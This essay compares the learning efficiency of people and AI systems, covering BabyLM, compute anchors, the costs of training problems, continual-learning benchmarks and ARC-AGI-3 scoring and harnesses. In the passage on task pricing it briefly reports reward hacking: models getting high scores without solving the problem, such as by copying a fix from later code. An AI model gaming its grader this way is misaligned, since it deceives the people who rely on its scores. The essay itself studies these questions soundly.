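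Counting words leaves out those cups, and almost everything else a child sees, touches and does. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* reviews the criticism that children learn language through their bodies and through other people, with innate biases and immediate feedback, while models have only text. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* notes that children understand and ask simple questions by the age of two, when they have heard about 10 million words, but early BabyLM entries could not. The differences in how children and models learn may help to explain this gap.

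The count for the models is incomplete too. Entrants may let a model read its material ten times, which for the 100-million-word category makes a billion words, or about 154 years of listening. They may also use a larger model as a teacher. The text the teacher writes for the pupil counts towards the limit, but the text the teacher was trained on does not. The count also leaves out the words entrants used on earlier designs that they discarded. A child's total likewise omits what her teachers had read and the evolutionary lines that died out.

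Choshen and colleagues set no limit on computing power, partly because, by some estimates, the BabyLM models are unlikely to use more computation than a child's brain. If those estimates are right, a model could need more words than a child and still use less computation to learn.

### Childhood and evolution as pretraining

If a tester counts the model's pretraining, it would be fair to also count whatever plays the same part in human learning. In a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested two candidates to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. They were the first thirteen to eighteen years of life and some three billion years of evolution. Sutskever saw similarities between pretraining and each of them, but didn't think it had a true human analogue.

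His doubt about childhood concerns the amount of data. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model gets and knows far less, but he thinks the teenager knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. This suggests that childhood is a much more efficient stage than pretraining. It doesn't justify leaving childhood out of the count, because without it a person could not go on to learn chess or the violin.

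Sutskever takes evolution more seriously as an explanation, at least for sight, hearing and movement. Teenagers can learn to drive in about ten hours, but he thinks he could already recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five, even though he had spent most of his time at home and seen little variety. Evolution may have supplied much of that skill. It may also have supplied emotions that let people judge whether they are doing well before they see the final result. He mentioned a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and still did well on tests, but took hours to choose his socks.

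Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them specifically, yet people learn them reliably too. Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning and not just a complicated set of priors. This is reasonable but incomplete, because people may learn algebra with abilities that evolved for something else, such as tracking objects and quantities. They have also usually had ten years of school before they write a program. Sutskever has a commercial interest in the answer, since his company is betting that better methods of learning exist, though he declined to describe his own ideas about them.

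Sutskever illustrated the difference between models and people with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. He compared today's models to the first student, but with even more practice.

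Patel then asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such people have "it", and that he had known one as an undergraduate. This names the student's prior without measuring it. The student may have had an unusual brain, or may have spent years on mathematical puzzles that no one recorded as programming practice. The two students also reached different levels, so their hours don't show how much practice each needed to learn the same skill. Patel suggested that a model might already get the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice from its pretraining data. A tester who then gave the model 100 hours' worth of extra training would wrongly conclude that it had learned as quickly as the second student.

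### Pricing a brain in computation and food

Ajeya Cotra wrote a draft report in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to forecast when someone could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy. To do this, she had to estimate how much computation the training would take. She based two of her estimates, which she called anchors, on the computation involved in childhood and in the evolution of the human brain.

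The lifetime anchor is the computation that one brain performs while a child grows into an adult. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, which was Cotra's central estimate, the total over 32 years (about 10^9 seconds) is about 10^24 operations. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that have lived since neurons first appeared, and comes to about 10^41. It is about 10^17 times larger for the same adult because it includes the computation that went into evolving the brain, which the lifetime anchor leaves out.

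The evolution anchor makes sense as a pessimistic answer to Cotra's question, because engineers might have to repeat something like evolution's search. But it is a poor measure of what one violin student brings to practice. Every other human benefits from the same search, and most of the animals in the total contributed nothing to the human brain. The information she inherited through her genes is also small compared with the search that produced it. The human genome has about three billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, so it can hold no more than about 750 megabytes. Chollet's definition of intelligence would count only the part of this information that helps with the task, however long evolution took to find it.

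Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar argument about energy at an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*, 2026). "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*, 2026). He mentioned twenty years of food and the 100 billion people who had ever lived and had learned to escape predators and do science. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), he objected to comparing the energy needed to train a model with the energy a person needs to answer one question, and proposed comparing the energy each uses per answer after training. He thought AI had "probably" caught up on that measure.

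A person who eats an average of 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 17 megawatt-hours of food energy in their first twenty years, and the brain uses perhaps a fifth of it. A hypothetical training run that used 50,000 megawatt-hours would match the food energy of about 2,900 people over the same period. If one person and one model each learned a single skill, the model would have used far more energy. But a company can run many copies of a trained model, which is impossible with a person.

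Counting the 100 billion ancestors doesn't help Altman's case much. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so those people's discoveries should be counted for the model as well as for the student. Only the student inherited a brain, but the engineers who built the model relied on inherited brains too.

His comparison of single answers is more plausible. In 2025 he put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses that much in about a minute, so the model would use less energy on any question that takes a person longer. But the figure is his own and predates OpenAI's later models, and long or complicated requests use more. It also measures the energy used to apply skills the model already has, so it can't show whether a person or the model needs less energy to learn a new one.

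### Spreading a fixed cost over many skills

Altman was right to object when people set one side's training against the other side's single answer. Economists avoid this mistake by separating a fixed cost, which someone pays once, from a marginal cost, which someone pays again for each additional unit. For a learner, the fixed cost F covers everything before practice starts, and the marginal cost *m* is the cost of learning one more skill. If the learner goes on to acquire *n* skills, the average cost of each is

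F/*n* + *m*

Here *n* is a number of skills, not the number of times the learner performs one of them.

One hypothetical AI system costs $24 million to prepare and $1 million for each skill it learns. A second costs $4 million to prepare and $3 million per skill.

| Skills learned | Average cost, first system | Average cost, second system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $25 million | $7 million |
| 5 | $5.8 million | $3.8 million |
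| 10 | $3.4 million | $3.4 million |
| 50 | $1.48 million | $3.08 million |
| 1,000 | $1.02 million | $3 million |

The second system needs much less preparation and practice for a single skill, the two need equal amounts for ten, and the first needs about a third as much as the second for a thousand. The comparison changes only because each system's preparation is divided among more skills.

The formula treats *m* as constant, but in real learners it varies somewhat, because some skills make later ones easier and the learner is better prepared for some than for others. F and *m* are also connected. In-context learning seems to need long pretraining, so a developer who reduces F may end up with a higher *m* for every skill.

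For the chess player, the formula's result depends heavily on how many skills the tester divides her childhood among. Twenty years at sixteen waking hours a day is 116,800 hours. If she goes on to master twelve skills at 5,000 hours each, and her whole childhood is divided among them, the average is about 14,700 hours per skill, nearly three times the practice alone. But she also learned to talk, read, cook and ride a bicycle in those years. If her childhood prepared her for 200 skills, each skill's share of those hours is only 584. The tester could not tell which division is correct by watching her play.

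Total cost is the right measure for someone who has to pay for the preparation. A company deciding whether to build a model needs it, and so did Cotra, because nobody can use a system that no one can afford to train. It is also the right measure for BabyLM, whose organisers want to know how efficiently a model can learn language from the beginning. A developer who prepares a system for only one skill should also report the total, because the cost of preparation can't be divided among several skills.

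Marginal cost is the right measure when the learner already exists and someone wants to give it a new goal, because refusing the new skill wouldn't recover what went into the earlier preparation. People use this measure when they call the chess player generally intelligent. They consider what it would take her to learn the violin now, without counting her childhood or the evolution of animals with neurons. The same measure should apply to an AI system, so its huge pretraining doesn't by itself count against its generality. But the skill has to be new to the system, unlike the syllabus that the robot student might already have had in memory.

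## Measuring what a new skill costs an AI system

After setting pretraining aside as a fixed cost, a tester measures the marginal cost of bringing the finished model to the criterion level in one more skill. For the violin student, that cost is mostly hours of practice. An AI system can gain a skill in several ways, which use different resources: text the model has to read, attempts, computing time, or the work of people who prepare its training.

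*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether AI agents improve over a series of work assignments, distinguishes two places where a system can keep what it learns. One is the model's weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts. The other is the state *s* of its harness, the software around the model that gives it text to read, carries out its actions and stores its files. Learning from an experience *e* is then an update U of one or both:

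(θ_new, *s*_new) = U(θ, *s*, *e*)

Developers usually leave θ unchanged while customers use a model, so whatever it learns on the job has to go into *s*.

### Four ways to teach a finished model

| Method | What it uses up | What remains afterwards | What people supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples or instructions in the prompt | Tokens, again on every use | Nothing, once the session ends | The examples or instructions |
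| Notes and tools that the agent keeps | Tokens to write them and to read them later | Files | A harness and usually some feedback |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Computation for a training run | Changed weights | Good solutions to imitate |
| Reinforcement learning on the task | Computation for many attempts at each problem | Changed weights | Problems, a place to practise and a grader |

Putting instructions in the prompt needs almost no preparation, but the model has to read them again for every task. Suppose a manual is 200,000 tokens long and a developer charges $2 per million tokens. Reading it costs 40 cents per task, so a $400 training run that taught the model the same content would pay for itself after a thousand tasks. That price is realistic for a short run, since OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* gives the example of four hours of training at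 $100 an hour for o4-mini, a model from 2025. The price doesn't include the work of writing the training problems.

An agent that keeps notes might record that one supplier lists its prices in cents, or save a short program that converts them. People can read and correct these files and copy them to another agent in seconds, which they can't do with a violinist's skill.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations makes a model more likely to reproduce the solutions it is shown. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build training tasks, report that a developer can train on a single good solution. This suits tasks that are easy to demonstrate but hard to grade. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says that people get less out of demonstrations. A teacher can tell a pupil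 that the capital of France is Paris, but can't show the pupil which muscles to move to say it. Similarly, the violin student can watch her teacher's bow stroke, but she has to find the movements herself.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the more successful approaches more likely. If all the attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing. The people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted problems that the model could already solve at least 2 or 3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. At 0.1%, it is about 6%. So a model with no chance of success at the start can't learn a skill this way unless someone first supplies easier problems.

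A person can learn from failures because she often notices what went wrong along the way. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing, for example, knows at once that she has made a mistake. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever pointed out that simple reinforcement learning gives the model no feedback until it has finished and the grader has scored the result, which may be thousands of steps later. He expects developers to give models a running estimate of how well they are doing, similar to the chess player's, which would let them learn more from each attempt.

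### The price of a training problem

Barber and Denain found that most problems for reinforcement learning cost $200 to $2,000 each, with rare software problems at $20,000. The replicas of websites and programs in which AI systems practise cost extra. A website replica costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. But one replica can be used for hundreds of problems. If a $300,000 replica is used for 300 problems, it adds $1,000 to the price of each.

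Much of the work goes into stopping models from getting a high score without solving the problem. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up the fix in a later version of the code that someone forgot to remove. The interviewees said finding experts to write problems was easier than managing them and checking their work.

Automation can make the practice environments much cheaper. *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites an average of about $4 per environment for AutoEnv, which uses language models to write the code. But Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that cheap problems are a false economy because the computation is so expensive. They assume that a model makes 64 attempts at each problem, writes 500,000 tokens per attempt, and could otherwise have sold those tokens for $15 per million:

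64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

If the developer uses the problem in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Erdil and his co-authors projected these figures for 2026. With the 100,000 tokens per attempt they considered typical in August 2025, a run would cost $96 per problem. They work for a company that builds such problems, so they have an interest in high prices. They also used the price xAI charged for output from its model Grok 4, which may be well above what the computation cost xAI.

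Spending on practice problems counts toward the marginal cost of a new skill only if the problems were made to teach that skill. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on practice environments over the following year, which would pay for a million problems at $1,000 each. A tester should count most of them as preparation, like pretraining, if their purpose was to improve the model in general.

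### Learning from one example

In some recent experiments, models needed very few training problems to improve. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on one example could improve a model's reasoning as much as training on thousands. In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and an artificial problem that combined several subjects worked even better.

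The model has to try the same problem many times, and someone has to find or design a problem that works this well. The first of these papers also suggests that the model could already reason before this training. In Chollet's terms, the model had strong priors, so the experiment shows how few examples it takes to bring out a skill that pretraining has mostly supplied. It doesn't show that one example is enough to teach a game with unfamiliar rules.

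### How the unit changes the ranking

Suppose a company needs workers who can process a new kind of insurance claim, and has 200 practice claims. A trainee does each claim once, which takes her an hour, and earns $30 an hour. Her supervisor spends 20 hours helping her, at $60 an hour. The company could instead train an AI system, which makes 64 attempts at each claim. The computation costs $480 per claim, and experts need two months and $1,000 per claim to turn the claims into training problems with a reliable grader. The training itself takes three days. If the trainee and the system both reach the same standard, their costs are:

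| Unit | Trainee | AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice claims | 200 | 200 |
| Attempts | 200 | 12,800 |
| Practice time | 5 weeks | 3 days |
| Time including preparation | 5 weeks | about 9 weeks |
| Other people's work | 20 hours | about 3,300 hours |
| Money, for one worker | $7,200 | $296,000 |
| Money per worker, for 1,000 workers | $7,200 | $296 |

The figure for other people's work assumes that the experts also earn $60 an hour and that their pay makes up the whole $1,000. The trainee is much cheaper if the company needs only one worker. But the company can copy the trained system, while every new trainee needs five weeks, so the system is cheaper if the company needs 42 or more workers. The system needs less practice time than the trainee but 64 times as many attempts.

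The choice of unit can also reverse the ranking of two AI systems. In *Continual Learning Exam*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 passed 286 assignments in a run that cost $720.56 and took 58.9 hours. Hy3 passed 164 in a run that cost $16.18 and took 80.3 hours. Hy3 was therefore cheaper per passed assignment (about 10 cents, compared with $2.50), but Opus 5 was faster (12 minutes, compared with 29). The comparison is rough because Opus 5 got further and so attempted harder assignments.

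Computation is the hardest unit to compare between people and machines. Engineers can count a computer's arithmetic operations, but for a brain they have to rely on estimates, such as Cotra's 10^15 operations a second. Energy is easier to compare because testers can measure it for both, though they must still decide which parts of the body or the data centre to include.

### Converting a chess master's practice into money

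The masters in Buenos Aires recalled practising for an average of 11,053 hours before they reached a rating of 2200. If a brain uses 20 watts, or 0.02 kilowatts, the energy for those hours is

11,053 hours × 0.02 kW ≈ 221 kWh

At an electricity price of $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that comes to about $44. It would be $12 for the fastest player in the sample and $94 for the slowest.

But brains don't run on mains electricity. A player who spends $10 a day on food would spend about $4,600 over 11,053 hours, or 461 full days, and the food would also supply the rest of her body. Nor is energy what makes practice expensive for most people. If she could have earned $25 an hour instead, the same practice cost her about $276,000 in lost wages, more than 6,000 times the price of the electricity:

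| What the tester counts | Calculation | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity for the brain | 221 kWh × $0.20 | $44 |
| Food | 461 days × $10 | $4,600 |
| Wages | 11,053 hours × $25 | $276,000 |

The wage of $25 an hour is also an assumption, and many of these players practised as children, who could not have earned that much. Still, any plausible adult wage would be far higher than the cost of running a brain, which here is less than half a cent an hour.

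Erdil and colleagues estimated that training a model on one reinforcement-learning problem over five training runs takes $2,400 worth of computation. The electricity for a chess master's whole practice costs less than 2% of that, but her lost wages would pay for the computation for 115 such problems. Whether becoming a chess master costs more or less than training a model on one problem therefore depends on whether the tester counts only the electricity or also her lost wages.

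Neither comparison shows which of them learns more cheaply. A training problem is only a small part of a skill, and nobody knows how many problems a model would need to learn something as hard for it as chess is for a person. The $2,400 is also a market price, which has to cover chips, buildings and profit as well as power, while the $44 covers only power. If power made up a tenth of that price, the comparable figure would be $240 per problem.

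The figures for both people and AI systems also leave out the work of coaches and problem-writers, earlier learning in childhood or pretraining, and the players and training runs that failed. They don't account for the developer's ability to copy the trained model, either.

### Testing whether agents improve with experience

A model that learns from its prompt loses what it learned when the session ends, so a tester also has to check what a system keeps. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives AI systems series of related problems in six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. In one series, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with misleading labels, using as few searches as it can. A system that remembers what the labels mean should need fewer searches with each question. Halfway through, the labels change,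 so some of what it has learned becomes wrong.

A strong model may do well on such problems without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system twice, once with its memory of the earlier problems and once without, and calculated

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the highest possible score is 1, its gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The best system in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record of everything so far in its prompt, gained 25.4%. When the same model kept notes instead, it gained 18.2%. One system with a specialised memory gained only 8.6%, although it cost the most to run. The systems often relied too much on the most recent problems and held on to early mistakes even after feedback.

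Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualSkillBench*, also compared models working through tasks in sequence with models starting each task afresh. They gave three models 100 tasks in each of five fields, such as law and finance, and let them write reusable instructions for themselves after each task. By their main measure, working in sequence improved the results in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field. They then tested two of the models in three fields without the written instructions, so the models could draw only on the earlier tasks and feedback. The average score was 0.57 with or without the instructions, compared with 0.47 when the models started each task afresh. The weakest model, GPT-4o, wrote more instructions than the others but reused them less.

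Some of this improvement may come from learning how answers are graded. One model's score on healthcare questions with a single short correct answer rose from 0.32 to 0.86, and it may have learned from feedback on earlier questions how to word its answers. Learning this is useful in a real job too, but it is a much smaller achievement than learning medicine.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer test of new knowledge, using 20 invented text games with hidden rules that contradict common sense. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch. Agents played each game five or ten times with fixed weights. When Claude Opus 5 had no record of earlier rounds, its scores fell by 5 points from the early rounds to the late ones, on a scale where the best players scored in the eighties. Its scores rose by 11 points when it could read the full record of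 earlier rounds, and by 21 when a harness also let it keep files and run calculations. Its weights were the same in all three cases, so the improvement depended on what the harness saved and what it let the model do.

Summarising could also do harm here. In a game about making gems, one system failed with a single combination of ingredients and wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. With the full record, it could have looked back and seen that it had based the rule on one failure.

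Li and colleagues also changed the characters or layout between rounds of some games while keeping the rules the same. Claude Sonnet 5 then improved by 2.2 points per round instead of 4.9. It tested every new boss's preferences from scratch, whereas Opus 5 applied what it had learned from earlier bosses, and its improvement slowed only a little. So even in a small game, a system can appear to learn a skill when it has mostly memorised one situation.

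College students played the same games. The best student in each game reached an average peak score of 84.3, and the best AI system reached 81.8. But the students' figure counts only the top scorer among 21 to 30 people, while the system's is an average over three runs. The top five students in each game averaged 75.1. The best systems therefore needed about as many rounds as good students did to learn these short games.

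Work assignments are harder. *Continual Learning Exam* consists of 120 tasks from 89 occupations, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an agent reviews a chip design, diagnoses a bug, fixes it, checks security and writes to customers about it. An agent passes an assignment and moves on to the next only if it meets every item on a checklist, which averages about 27 items. Even with feedback and a second try, the best system passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in only 28 tasks. These scores measure how well the systems do the work, but not how much they learned from it. Measuring that would require repeating the test with the agent's files erased before each task.

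Unlike human skill, files don't fade. The expert pianists had to keep practising, while an agent's notes are the same after a year without use. The notes can still go out of date, as the database test shows, and the agent has to use tokens every time it reads them.

### Whether a model with fixed weights can learn a job

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that a language model doesn't learn once it is in use, because its weights never change. He thinks it makes no sense to expect a system like that to have the expertise of someone with a doctorate. His argument starts from what he calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulation. An agent can only have a rough picture of the world, so it has to keep adjusting that picture to the part it is in.

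Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, objects that developers stop the deeper kind of learning before the model starts work. He doesn't object to pretraining, and he accepts that a model can use new information in its prompt. He gave the example of people who lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. He thinks AI systems also need to be able to replace something they have relied on for years.

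Updating a model's weights after every experience can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one new example damages much of what the model had learned before. Javed said that Cursor, a company that makes programming software, reduces the problem by collecting data from many users and updating its model on all of it together. But this doesn't help a customer who wants to teach a model something only she needs.

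Sutton thinks forgetting can be completely solved. He would give each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights hardly change, and regularly add new random units to the network so that it can keep forming new concepts. He and Javed, who have a company to promote, hope to get these methods working together in the next couple of years, so nobody yet knows how well they would work in a large language model.

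Patel is concerned with how hard it is to teach a model, as distinct from how much data it needs. A senior researcher can train a junior one by talking with them and showing them code, but to teach a model by reinforcement learning, people have to design a graded exercise for every step. The 3,300 hours of experts' work in the insurance example is an invented figure, but it illustrates the kind of effort he means. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported in January that Demis Hassabis also listed learning from a few examples, continuous learning and long-term memory among the abilities that AI systems still lacked.

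Sonya Huang, who interviewed Sutton and Javed, suggested that a model could keep the skills everyone needs in its weights and get whatever is specific to one user from its context. That way, a note about one customer can't damage the model's knowledge of French, and the user can delete the note if it is wrong. The experiments also give this idea some support. A model that discovers the rules of an unfamiliar game and then plays better has learned something in the ordinary sense, even if its weights haven't changed, so Sutton's claim that such models don't learn at all is too strong.

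But the same experiments give little reason to think that context and notes are already enough. The best system in *Continual Learning Bench* achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement, though newer models have since appeared. Keeping a full record of past work did best there, but the record becomes longer and more expensive to read every day, and eventually no longer fits in the prompt. The agent then has to summarise it or leave parts out, and several systems went wrong when summarising.

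Sutskever doesn't expect even a very advanced system to start with every skill. He told Patel that a human being is not an AGI in the usual sense, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He imagines releasing a system like a brilliant fifteen-year-old, which would learn to be a programmer or a doctor by doing the work. Patel added that copies of such a system could learn different jobs and combine what they had learned, so only one copy would need to learn each skill.

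Patel also guessed that a new researcher at Sutskever's company becomes productive within six months, which is about 1,000 hours of work. In *Continual Learning Exam*, the best system spent an average of half an hour on each task before moving to a different one. An agent does more in half an hour than a person does, but a test this short can't show whether the agent's notes would still help after months in one job or would have become too long and contradictory to use.

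## Comparing people and AI systems on the same unfamiliar task

A tester can directly compare a person and an AI system by giving both the same task and counting what each uses to learn it. The task has to be new to both, so that neither starts with part of the skill, and short enough that many people will attempt it for a modest payment. Video games meet both conditions fairly well, and researchers have used them for this purpose for more than ten years.

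### Two hours of Atari

In 2015, researchers at DeepMind reported that the deep Q-network, a reinforcement-learning system, could learn to play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. They compared it with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. The network trained on 200 million frames of each game. At 60 frames a second, that is about 926 hours, or about 460 times as much practice as the tester had.

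Brenden Lake and his co-authors discussed one of these games, Frostbite, in 2017. The player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. The original network scored less than a tenth of what the tester did. Improved versions did much better, but only after the same enormous amount of practice. Lake and his co-authors also pointed out that someone who has learned Frostbite can immediately switch to a different goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or staying alive as long as possible. The network would need retraining for each goal, the same problem Millidge described for policies trained on one reward.

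People can become competent at such games in less than two hours. According to *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026), a 2017 study of Atari players by Pedro Tsividis and others found that people learn new video games within minutes.

Later researchers limited their agents to about as much practice as the human tester had. The usual limit is 100,000 decisions per game, each lasting four frames, which is slightly less than two hours of play. In 2021, EfficientZero beat the human score on the median game within this limit. It made up for having less practice by using more computation to learn a model of each game and plan with it.

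The human baseline in these comparisons is weak because one tester can't represent people in general. Many Atari games also contain familiar objects, such as ladders and keys, and Dubey and colleagues showed how much slower people become without such clues.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, avoids some of these problems. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. This definition is close to Chollet's view of intelligence. The foundation describes the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

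Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line, and the player has to cover all the yellow targets. The third level adds a mirror line that the player can move. Other games also start with an easy level, and their later levels add rules or combine earlier ones.

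The designers left letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. They assumed only very basic knowledge, for example that objects persist, that things fall and that some objects pursue goals. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

The designers also tried to prevent players from winning by luck. Except in the opening levels, a program that plays at random should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. In one opening level, random play wins once in 355 attempts. The precaution mattered because a program had won an earlier competition largely by trying a great many clicks. It had learned which clicks changed the picture, but it still took 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels, or more than 14,000 per level, according to ARC Prize's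 *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025).

Anyone can play 25 of the games online. ARC Prize keeps another 55 semi-private for testing commercial models and 55 fully private for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

ARC Prize invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while the technical paper reports 486 across 414 candidate games. Each person came for 90 minutes and attempted about nine games. They had one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each game, though they could restart the level they were on. Half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes.

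### Scoring by actions

ARC Prize scores AI systems by the number of actions they need. An action is a turn in which the player submits a move that affects the game. Reasoning, running a calculation or calling a tool between turns does not count. The total includes both exploration, in which the player finds out how the game works, and execution, in which the player carries out a plan. It therefore combines the actions needed to learn the game with those needed to perform the task once.

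If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI system takes *a*, its score for the level is

(*h* / *a*)²

A system's score on each level is the ratio of the baseline number of actions to the number it took, squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Squaring the ratio penalises systems that try everything until something works. A system gets nothing for levels it doesn't finish. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first.

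A score of 1% is therefore very different from solving 1% of the levels. To save money, ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the baseline on a level. A system that finished every level just within this limit would score only 4%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* similarly objected at the launch that people and machines were not on the same scale. "Humans solve 100%" meant that somebody had finished each game, while the AI scores measured one system's efficiency across all of them.

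In April 2026, ARC Prize changed two of its scoring rules, including how it sets the baseline for each level. The baseline had been the second-best player's action count, which could depend on a lucky early choice. It is now the median action count among the players who finished the level, or the higher of the middle two counts if an even number finished. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 30, 50, 60 and 90 actions. The old baseline would be 30 and the new one 50, so a system that takes 60 actions would now score 69% instead of 25%.

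The other change raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. A system can now make up for a poor level by doing better than people on others, although its score for a whole game still can't exceed 100%. For example, a system that scores 70% on the third level of a five-level game and the maximum on the other four would have got 94% under the old rules and now gets 100%. So a perfect score no longer guarantees that the system matched the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize describes it that way. A system also reaches 115% on a level with only about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, so the score doesn't reflect any larger advantage.

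### From below 1% to 99.9%

The best score at the March launch was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Under the revised rules, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports later scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, with two harnesses and reports a result for each in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

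| Model | Harness | Score on the semi-private games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | Official, at launch | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Official | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Official | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it carries over only the notes a model writes for its next turn. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning from earlier turns and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it.

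The harness affected Astra's scores more than how long it reasoned. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, even with reasoning switched off. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. On the games it solved with both harnesses, Astra used about half as many tokens with the Provider Adapter.

Astra scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter at the highest reasoning setting. With this setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Models that worked out the rules of a game generally played it about as efficiently as people did, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even in games they could solve.

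### How much of the score belongs to the harness

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows GPT-5.6 Sol, with retained reasoning and compaction enabled, solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting score of 38.3% with the official 7.8%, but the two scores come from different sets of games. On the 25 public games, Han and colleagues give 13.33% for the official harness, which fits OpenAI's claim that its score tripled.

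Chollet replied that settings available to every customer are acceptable if the developer didn't make them for ARC-AGI-3 and the tester reports them along with the cost. He still ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He had argued in March that a general system should handle a new task without special help, because ordinary people can.

The distinction is reasonable, because a harness can contain much of the solution. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on others. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize also published a program that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying what people did.

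Han and colleagues used a more general harness and added its features one at a time. The model was GPT-5.6 Sol throughout, so its weights stayed the same:

| What GPT-5.6 Sol had | Score on the public games |
| --- | --- |
| The official harness, with each picture as a grid of numbers | 13.33% |
| Images instead of numbers | 47.32% |
| More actions and more time | 51.66% |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.82% |
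| Two files for notes | 70.05% |
| A store of all earlier images, which it could inspect | 94.10% |
| Exact colour values for any part of an image | 99.00% |

With the full harness, Claude Opus 5 scored 100% and used 57.4% fewer actions than the human baseline. The public games are easier than the private ones, and Han and colleagues could study them while designing the harness, so these scores are weaker evidence than Astra's.

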